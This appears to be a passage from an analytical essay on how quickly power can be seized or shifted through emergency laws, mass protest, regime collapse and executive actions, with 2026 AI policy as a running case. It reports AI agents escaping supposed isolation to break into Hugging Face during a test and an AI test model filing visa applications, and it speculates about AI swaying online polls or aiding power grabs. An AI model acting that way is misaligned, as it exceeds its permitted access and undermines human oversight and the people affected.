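Doubters won expiry dates for 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The government used one of the other two to secretly collect records of most Americans' phone calls. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised this, and Congress ended the practice a month later, more than 13 years after passing the law.

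The bank rescue began on 20 September 2008, when the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for 700 billion dollars to buy bad mortgage assets. Two Treasury officials had written an emergency plan, known as "break the glass", that April. On 29 September the House rejected the bill by 228 to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 7% that day. The Senate added tax breaks and higher insurance for bank deposits, and passed the bill by 74 to 25 on 1 October. The House passed it by 263 to 171 on 3 October, and President Bush signed it within hours.

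Congress had objected to a clause in the three-page version that ruled out court review, and the final law allowed some. Within two weeks after it passed, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks, which was not the plan it had presented. Congress cut the limit to 475 billion dollars in 2010, and the Treasury's power to make new commitments ended that October.

British ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law on 25 March. It ran to more than 300 pages, but civil servants had already drafted a bill for pandemic flu after an exercise in 2016. Ministers imposed the lockdown itself on 26 March under a public health law from 1984 rather than the new act. Police struggled to apply the new powers, and when prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act that spring, they found that all were wrong. Most of the temporary powers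 expired after two years.

In all three cases, the time for deliberation and objection shrank. Drafting took only days because officials had done much of the work earlier, while the courts and the people who had to carry out the laws worked at roughly their usual pace. An AI could have written the drafts in an hour, but that would have saved no more than eight days. It could be more useful before a crisis, because it could prepare good proposals for dozens of emergencies, while a ministry has the staff to prepare for only a few.

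### Germany in 1933

At least some of the powers in each of these three laws later expired or were ended by a vote in Congress, but Adolf Hitler kept all the powers he gained in 1933. He had been chancellor for four weeks, in a coalition cabinet, when the Reichstag building burned on 27 February. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, allowed detention without charge and let the national government take over the powers of the German states. Police arrested thousands of Communists. In the election of 5 March the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote. On 23 March parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that broke the constitution. The act took effect the next day, 25 days after the fire.

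German presidents had already issued emergency decrees throughout the previous three years of crisis, and parliament had passed enabling acts in 1923. Hitler had wanted his own enabling act before the Reichstag fire.

The Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority and received 444 votes. All 81 Communist members and 26 Social Democrats were absent, most of them in prison, in hiding or abroad. The act would have passed even if every absent member had voted against it, because 444 votes were 68.6% of all 647 seats. With everyone present, however, Hitler would have needed the 70 or so votes of the Catholic Centre Party. Its leaders accepted his promises to respect the churches and the courts while armed stormtroopers stood around the chamber.

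The Enabling Act was supposed to last four years, but Hitler's government had it renewed each time, and both it and the Reichstag Fire Decree lasted until Germany's defeat in 1945. An expiry date protects a country only if someone still in office can refuse to renew the law. Before the fire, the Nazis already controlled the Prussian police through Hermann Göring and had enrolled their own stormtroopers as auxiliaries. The crisis gave them legal cover and compliant partners, but they already had armed men to carry out the arrests, which someone with only a chancellor's trust would have lacked.

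### The AI incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 26 August OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on the attack. One of the groups, METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

By then the problem was plain, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills before Congress by mid-September. President Donald Trump's willingness to act was less clear. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in the same month that he signed an accord on the subject.

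| Date | Step | Days since the attack began | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Reports on the attack | 46 | None |
| 9 September | California laws on AI evaluators and auditors | 60 | State law |
| 12 September | Essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urging a slower pace | 63 | None |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 76 | Company decision |
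| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | 80 | Voluntary |
| 9 October | White House task force calls incident reporting mandatory | 90 | Unclear |
| 16 November | Federal rule on rented computing power | 128 | Binding |
| 3 December | Federal permitting law | 145 | Binding |
| 31 December | Target date for hiring outside auditors | 173 | Voluntary |

Steps that one person or company could take alone happened quickly once someone wanted to take them. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and OpenAI's pause followed within two weeks. The accord came 17 days after the essay. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page accord in which the companies promise internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The signatories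 agreed only that turning these promises into law may make sense "over time".

Even voluntary promises, which involved no legislature, needed months to carry out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that each company would hire its auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January, four months after signature.

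The White House also created a Super Intelligence Force, named after its preferred term for AI. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. A day later the task force declared that reporting such incidents was mandatory, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The announcement gave no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. On 17 October the head of the force, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so the legal rule behind the declaration may not exist yet.

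No federal law on the safety of AI models had passed by 4 December, almost five months after the attack. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Its recommendations are due in mid-February, counting 120 days from that meeting. The Justice Department issued guidance on 3 December about how existing law applies to companies that use AI, but said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

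*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would let the commerce secretary order emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

The binding measures of these months mostly dealt with issues other than the Hugging Face attack. The permitting law signed on 3 December speeds up federal approval of energy projects and requires new data centres to plan either to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Senators had introduced the bill only in September, and on 9 November they voted 73 to 25 to take it forward, as Crowell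 & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) noted. Kingdon's theory explains the bill's quick progress well, because Congress had argued over similar bills since at least 2022, voters were angry about electricity prices and the president wanted more construction. California's two September laws also began as bills in early 2025, well before the attack became known.

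The November rule on computing power followed a separate scandal. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US officials believed a woman close to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues record that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule 18 days later, aimed at Chinese developers who rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week after that, the department put seven Asian companies on its trade blacklist. It could act this fast because it already had the legal powers.

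The AI companies' promises may have been less voluntary than they seem. In June, before the attack, Trump had ordered a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that officials can punish a company without any clear statute. It also reports that Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, said export controls would probably be used again on a company that does not "cooperate". Cato is a libertarian institute and tends to distrust regulators, but outsiders can't easily check how much choice the companies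 have, because the government has not published the testing framework it finalised in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Congress moved much more slowly than in 2001 or 2008, partly because the president opposed binding rules. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points out that overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members. The modest harm also slowed Congress. The State Department processed none of the visa applications, for example, whereas in 2008 members could watch share prices fall as they voted. A far worse AI incident might remove both obstacles, but nothing that happened in 2026 tests this.

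### Windows that never open

People remember crises that produced emergency laws more easily than crises that didn't. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, and senators from both parties had a bill ready. On 17 April 2013 it got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. After another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May 2022, Congress passed a narrower gun law in 31 days. The problem had hardly changed in ten years, but enough Republican senators were now willing to negotiate.

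In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), a study of many mass shootings, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found that a shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in a state by 15% over the following year. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions doubled. They found no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened restrictions. A crisis can therefore create an opportunity to change the law, but the change may be the opposite of what most people would expect, depending on who has a majority in the legislature.

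### Predicting and creating windows

Some opportunities to change policy come on a schedule. Kingdon noted that budgets and expiring laws force legislators to decide by a known date. The yearly US defence bill is another scheduled opportunity, and in November members of both parties were trying to use it to limit chip exports. Someone with an AI lead could prepare for these dates, but everyone else could prepare for them too.

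Crises have no timetable, though their frequency still sets rough odds. If usable crises arrive at random, once every M months on average, the chance of at least one during a lead of L months is

P = 1 − e^(−L/M)

If a country has one usable crisis every five years on average, a twelve-month lead has an 18% chance of containing at least one. Someone who could use a crisis in any of five unrelated countries would have a 63% chance. Both percentages are based on an invented crisis rate. A period of fast AI progress would probably bring more crises than usual, and would leave less attention for each.

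Anyone willing to cause or fake a crisis can shorten the wait for one. On 7 August 1964, Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in Vietnam, three days after reports of an attack on two American destroyers. Historians now think that attack almost certainly never happened. The House voted 416 to 0. Officials had drafted a similar resolution by June, and Congress did not repeal the one it passed until 1971. A real attack two days before the reported one had made the reports easy to believe, and the Johnson administration may at first have believed them too. The case shows that a false report can speed up a political decision, at least when the government itself is asking for new powers.

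It is much harder to control what people demand once they are frightened. The incidents of 2026 came from the companies with the most advanced AI and led to calls to restrain those companies. Anyone who hopes to use the next AI emergency to gain power also faces opponents who are preparing for it. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI caucus that plans to respond rapidly after incidents, and in November California published recommendations for AI safety laws that include ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Three federal bills to restrict the strongest models are already in draft.

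## Mass protest and sudden regime collapse

In most of the crises described so far, the government stayed in office and gained new powers. But mass protests can remove a government without an election, a court ruling or a vote in parliament, and some have done so within days.

### Thresholds

Whether people join a protest often depends on how many others have already joined, because each person's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will.

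Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window whatever the others do. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join because everyone else would need to see at least two people rioting. The two groups are almost identical, yet an observer would probably describe the first as ten radicals and the second as a vandal among nine peaceful citizens. Granovetter's own example had 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99.

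Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by round t, and F(x) the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, which measures how much the thresholds vary, is 12, the equation gives a riot that stops at about four people. If it is 13, everyone joins. The growth is also very uneven. About 16 people have joined after eight rounds, 45 after ten and all 100 after twelve, so someone watching the eighth round would see only a small disturbance that had been growing slowly.

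Real crowds may be less sensitive than the group of ten to small changes in who is present. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity. For example, someone with a threshold of 2 might impulsively join a single rioter, allowing the riot to grow even if nobody present has a threshold of 1.

### Hidden opposition

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that nobody knows the thresholds in advance because people who dislike their government often hide it for their own safety. He calls this preference falsification. In his model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of lying about their views. The more support people expect the opposition to have, the more of them find it worthwhile to be honest.

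Kuran compares societies in which everyone publicly supports the government. In one, the opposition gains lasting support only if people come to expect that more than half of society supports it, and its support then settles at 80%. In another, an expected share of just over 20% is enough, and everyone ends up supporting the opposition. The two societies look equally calm beforehand. Kuran measures "revolutionary potential" as the size of the shift in public support minus the rise in expected support needed to start it, which gives 0.3 for the first society and 0.8 for the second.

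Preference falsification makes revolutions fast because most of the people who join already wanted change and only have to stop hiding it. Revolutions are also hard to predict for this reason, since nobody could count those people while they hid their views. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled Iran, a CIA study called the country an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

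If Kuran is right, when many people hide their opposition to a government, someone could start a cascade of protest just by convincing them that many others share it. This can't start a revolution where too few people privately want one. Experiments on AI persuasion may therefore be a poor guide to this route to power, because they measure changes in people's own opinions rather than in their beliefs about what others think.

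### The Leipzig demonstrations

In June 1953 about 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt, which Soviet tanks put down. According to Susanne Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), the country saw no more mass demonstrations until the autumn of 1989, when people in Leipzig marched on 13 Mondays in a row. By her estimate, turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November.

Estimates for the other Mondays vary. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* gives about 5,000 people for the first march, while The Local gives 8,000 and also gives figures for 9 and 16 October. The highest estimate for 23 October comes from German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. Two Los Angeles Times reports from those weeks (Los Angeles Times, 1989; *E. Germans Hold Big Protests*) gave lower numbers.

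| Monday in 1989 | Later estimate | Reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000–8,000 | – |
| 9 October | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 | At least 100,000 |
| 23 October | 250,000 | More than 100,000 |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | – |

By the later estimates, the crowd grew roughly 9- to 14-fold in the first two weeks and about fourfold in the next four. Lohmann, in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, interprets the marches as making hidden information public. People who had stayed home learned from each turnout how many others were unhappy enough to take a risk. An unexpectedly large crowd gave them more reason to join than one of the usual size, and ordinary citizens were better evidence of wide discontent than known dissidents.

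The march of 9 October mattered most. The authorities had assembled a massive security force and expected violence, but local leaders chose restraint, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*. Marching became much safer after that. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, resigned on 18 October, 23 days after the first march, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

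The dissidents who had helped to start the marches gained little power. In East Germany's free election of March 1990, the alliance that included New Forum, the best-known opposition group of the previous autumn, won 2.9% of the vote. The winners were allies of the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, and had money and an experienced party behind them. East Germany became part of West Germany that October.

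### Recent collapses

Other governments have fallen about as quickly. The political scientist Mark Beissinger found that urban revolts unfold over days and weeks rather than years because crowds gather close to the centres of power (summarised in LSE, 2024). He gives Egypt's 18-day revolution as an example in Democracy Paradox's *Mark Beissinger on Urban Civic Revolutions* (2022). The table below lists 17 days for Egypt because it excludes the first day.

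| Country | First mass protest or attack | Leader's fall | Days | Who held power next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 17 December 2010 | 14 January 2011 | 28 | Former ministers, then an elected coalition from December 2011 |
| Egypt | 25 January 2011 | 11 February 2011 | 17 | A council of generals, for 16 months |
| Bangladesh | 1 July 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 35 | An interim government, for 18 months |
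| Nepal | 8 September 2025 | 9 September 2025 | 1 | An interim government, for six months |
| Madagascar | 25 September 2025 | 14 October 2025 | 19 | An army colonel |
| Syria (armed offensive) | 27 November 2024 | 8 December 2024 | 11 | The leader of the offensive |

Nepal comes closest to supporting the idea that outsiders can gain political power within days. Young people were already angry about corruption when the government blocked most social media in early September 2025. Police shot protesters on 8 September. The next day a crowd burned down the parliament building and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) notes that the peaceful march turned violent very quickly.

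Activists then used Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players, to debate who should lead the country. Their group there had more than 100,000 members. In an online poll of about 7,700 people, roughly half chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. The president appointed her on 12 September, after talks that included the head of the army. She had six months to organise an election, which took place on 5 March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won, and Balendra Shah, a rapper who had been mayor of Kathmandu, became prime minister.

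Anyone with a Discord account could vote in the poll, from any country. An AI running a few thousand accounts could probably have changed the result, and Discord itself could have done so more easily. But the poll had no legal force. It mattered because the president and the army would accept its winner, and they might well have refused someone less respected than Karki, a former chief justice. She also held power only until voters chose someone else.

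### Who gains power after a collapse

These cases show that a leader can lose power very quickly. They are much weaker evidence that a challenger can gain it quickly, because those who brought the leader down usually did not rule afterwards.

In Egypt, the generals were still in charge a year after President Hosni Mubarak fell. In June 2012, voters elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, which was founded in 1928, and the army removed him a year later. In Tunisia, the new coalition's leading party was Ennahda, an Islamist party that had existed since the 1980s, mostly underground or in exile. In Bangladesh, the economist Muhammad Yunus was still running the interim government after a year. A party founded in 1978 won the election that followed. The new party that grew out of the uprising won only a handful of seats, according to Nonviolence International's *From Social Media to the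 Frontline*.

Chenoweth and Cebul observe that movements without leaders can mobilise fast and are hard to suppress. But the lack of leaders may also explain why recent movements gain so little, because nobody can make a binding promise in negotiations or stop a group of supporters from burning down a parliament. An organisation that already has leaders and members can bargain for power while the protesters are still deciding what they want. RevDem's *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time* (2022) reports a similar conclusion from Beissinger's long-run data, that revolutions now succeed more often but have more ambiguous consequences.

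Armies were decisive in all these cases. Protests can give officers a reason to change sides, but the officers then decide who takes power. The Tunisian and Egyptian armies did not fight to save their presidents, and Bangladesh's generals would not fire on the crowds marching towards the prime minister's residence. In Madagascar, protests began over water and power cuts. An elite army unit called CAPSAT joined them, and its commander then became president. The same unit had helped bring the fallen president, Andry Rajoelina, to power in 2009.

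If someone with an AI lead managed to start an uprising, a general or an established party would therefore probably take power. That might still help the person who started it if they already had influence over the new rulers, or if the fallen government was a rival's and months of confusion lengthened their lead. Either plan would depend on events they could no longer control.

### Armed offensives

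Syria's government fell to an army rather than to mass protest. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the attack, took Aleppo within days and Damascus in eleven days. Its commander, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president in January 2025 and was still in power a year after the government fell.

A cascade probably helped, since soldiers also watch what others do. A unit that expects its neighbours to surrender has little reason to fight alone. The Afghan army collapsed even faster in August 2021, when Kabul fell nine days after the first provincial capital.

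But both victors had spent many years preparing. Syria's civil war had begun in 2011, and al-Sharaa's group had governed much of Idlib province since 2017, so it already had fighters, tax collectors and officials. The Taliban had been fighting for almost 20 years. An AI might plan such an offensive better, but it would still need an army to carry it out.

A foreign army can remove a leader even faster, without replacing the people around him. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a single night. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with most of his government still in place, though under heavy pressure from Washington.

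### How often campaigns fail

Lists of fallen leaders omit those who stayed in power, so the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and colleagues built the NAVCO dataset partly to record failed campaigns as well as successful ones. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) counts 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win territorial independence. A campaign counts as successful if it achieves its goal within a year of its peak, regardless of who rules afterwards. Egypt's 2011 uprising can therefore count as a success even though generals later ruled the country.

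| | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failed, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Succeeded, 2010–2019 | Under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns succeed much less often than they did in the 1990s, when 65% of them succeeded. Chenoweth and Cebul report that 46% of 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 succeeded, a period that includes both the 1990s and the later decline. The rate was 56% among campaigns in which young people made up most of the front line. The Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard's Ash Center where both of them work, says on its website that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010. The website doesn't explain how the lab counted these cases, and the figure may not apply to campaigns to remove a leader, many of which aren't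 mainly about democracy.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined the data behind *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They concluded that the data give no clear basis for saying that peaceful campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. Some results had been misreported, and others depended on which statistical model was used. Their criticism concerns whether nonviolence causes success, and it has less bearing on the simple count of how many campaigns fail.

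Even that count probably overstates the chance of success for an uprising that is still being planned. NAVCO includes only campaigns that had already attracted at least 1,000 people, and most calls to protest never attract that many.

The campaigns also take much longer than the table of collapses suggests. Chenoweth has put the average nonviolent campaign at about three years and the average violent one at about nine. A few very long campaigns raise these averages, so many campaigns are shorter. Chenoweth also counts from an earlier point than Beissinger does when he describes revolts that last days or weeks. Chenoweth notes that the movements that brought down rulers such as Mubarak were often the result of years of effort.

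One possible reason for the falling success rate is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they have wide support. Chenoweth finds changes in the movements themselves more convincing. At their peak, campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7% of the country's population, compared with 1.3% since 2010. Newer movements also rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* (Thaler 2026) lists governments' growing capabilities among the reasons for pessimism.

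The same wave of youth protests that brought down the governments of Nepal and Madagascar failed elsewhere. Chenoweth and Cebul report that Moroccan security forces arrested thousands of people, and that a crackdown in Tanzania killed more than a thousand people. Serbian students had been protesting for over a year without removing their president. In Iran, protests over the collapse of the currency began spreading across the country in late December 2025. Security forces killed thousands in January, and the government stayed in power.

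As a rough illustration, suppose a campaign has a 34% chance of removing the leader and, if it succeeds, its organisers have a 25% chance of holding power afterwards (the 25% is invented). The organisers' overall chance is then 8.5%, or less if the campaign could take longer than the AI lead.

### Better information about private views

If uncertainty about other people's opinions holds cascades back, better information might seem to make them easier to start. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) describes a popular version of this idea, in which social media endangers any regime that depends on preference falsification.

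*A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* (Barbera and Jackson, 2016) shows that a little information can prevent a revolt that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose a revolt needs 60% of the population, and people believe that about 70% probably want one. If they know nothing more, all the supporters may turn out and win. But if each person learns the views of one stranger, about 30% of the supporters will meet an opponent. If this discourages them, only 49% of the population will turn out. The other supporters can foresee this, so they stay at home too. With much more information, everyone would know the true level of support, and a revolt would happen whenever it could succeed.

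Supporting a revolt in private also differs from being willing to join one. In their model, someone takes part if

p × V ≥ (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance of success, V is the benefit of having taken part in a successful revolt and C is the cost of having taken part in a failed one. If C is four times V, people need to be at least 80% sure of success. If the government doubles the punishment, they need to be 89% sure. A message of support online costs almost nothing, so it is poor evidence that its author will take such a risk, whereas a street protest shows how many people will. AI makes this difference larger, because it can produce a million supportive messages but can't put a crowd in a square.

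Even someone who knew exactly what people want could not always predict what they will do. Lohmann gives an example in which ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them protest. Each gains one unit if it falls and knows only his or her own cost of protesting, which is equally likely to be anything between zero and one. People protest if their cost is lower than the chance that their own participation will be decisive. Three outcomes are consistent with these rules: nobody protests, each person protests with a probability of about 4%, or each protests with a probability of about 28%. With the same people and the same costs, the regime's chance of falling is therefore zero, about 0.5% or about 57%, depending on what they expect one another to do.

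A company that runs a popular chatbot may learn more about private political views than any pollster, since people tell it things they wouldn't say in public. If the company published the true level of discontent and people believed the figures, it could start a cascade in a society like Kuran's second one. The police could use the same records to find the people most likely to act first. In the group of ten, they could stop the riot by detaining only the person with threshold 0. In a real crowd they would have to detain many more, for the reason Macy and Evtushenko give, but AI would make those people easier to find. A government that knew how unpopular it was could instead make concessions before anyone marched.

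Better information therefore seems more likely to help governments than crowds, at least where the government can get the data and keep it secret. The police can act on a list that only they have seen, but a protest cascade depends on people knowing that others have seen the same information. The fall in protest success rates since 2010, as smartphones spread, is consistent with this view, but Chenoweth's explanation about smaller movements fits the same numbers. A leaked government file could also reverse the advantage by showing citizens that most of them want the government gone.

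## Political decisions that can take effect within months

Some government decisions need only one person's signature, rather than the thousands of people who must act together in a protest. Presidents, ministers and company heads can use their existing powers without an election or a new law, as Governor Abbott did when he paused new connections for Texas data centres. For anyone who hopes to gain power by persuasion, winning over one official is much easier than winning over everyone whose agreement a law needs. The official also has to stay persuaded only until the signing, so it matters less that the effect of a conversation fades within weeks.

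Such decisions are weaker than laws because the official who made them can reverse them, and judges, successors and civil servants can stop or delay them. But someone with a twelve-month lead in AI needs them to last only as long as the lead does.

### Export controls

Export controls limit what companies may sell or show to foreigners. The US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, with immediate effect. It did this to an AI developer in June 2026, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

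Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most advanced model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* dates the release to 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the government arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access to both models for every customer.

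The letter gave no details of the security concern. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release.

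Anthropic's executives then negotiated with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that his department eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, after the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The export control had lasted 18 days, which gave the courts little time to decide whether such controls can legally regulate access to an AI model at all.

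The government got a similar result from OpenAI without a letter. Sam Altman said the company would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved, as the government had requested. OpenAI objected to such requests becoming normal but complied.

One company's report to the government therefore seems to have been enough to take another company's best model off the market within hours. A rival that arranged this would have gained only 18 days, and the order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models. The order also hit one of the leading developers, so leading developers have as much reason to fear this power as to want it.

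Controls on chips can hurt a rival more, because a developer without chips can't train new models, but they can be just as short-lived. In April 2025 the US government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 AI chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in July, and within days the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The ban, which one official could impose by letter, had lasted about three months. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip, and the US government could not prevent this.

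### Supplier bans and purchases

A government can also refuse to buy from a company and forbid its contractors to use the company's products. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) describes how the US defence department did this to Anthropic, with which it had a $200 million contract. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Four days later, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. His department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

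Hegseth made the two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August a California judge set one aside because the law behind it covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge also found the designation was unlawful retaliation.

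On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, so the two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now ban any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

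The victory in California did not end the ban. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) put it, the government "only had to win once". Suppose that a court would strike down each legal basis for a ban with probability *q*, independently of the others. A ban with *n* legal bases then survives with probability

1 − *q*ⁿ

If each legal basis for a ban has an independent 50% chance of being upheld, a ban with two has a 75% chance of surviving and a ban with three has almost 88%. Real cases are not independent, because the same facts come up in each, but a ban is still harder to remove when the government has several statutes to choose from. Additional veto players, by contrast, make it harder for a government to pass a law.

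Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By then the ban had lasted more than eight months. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. A court may yet find the ban unlawful, but a ruling next year would come too late to help a company whose rival needed only a year.

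The ban did Anthropic little visible harm. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) noted that the designation doesn't keep Anthropic out of the rest of the federal government. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in its latest funding round. Some contractors may still drop Claude completely, because it isn't clear whether the ban covers products such as accounting software that runs on Claude. A smaller company that depended on defence work would have suffered much more.

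Governments take longer to buy something than to ban it. US agencies must normally let companies compete for a contract, though they can skip this when the need is urgent. On 27 November 2026 Poland's defence ministry signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million for Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that helps commanders analyse a battlefield. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* quotes the defence minister as saying that no agreement had ever been analysed more thoroughly, so work on the deal probably began long before it was signed.

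A purchase can outlast many decisions that are more formal, because the buyer comes to depend on the product. France's domestic intelligence service began using Palantir's software in 2016, after the Paris terrorist attacks, and France did not say until June 2026 that the service would switch to a domestic supplier. An AI company that sold its system to a ministry while briefly ahead of its rivals might keep the customer well after they had caught up.

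### Executive orders

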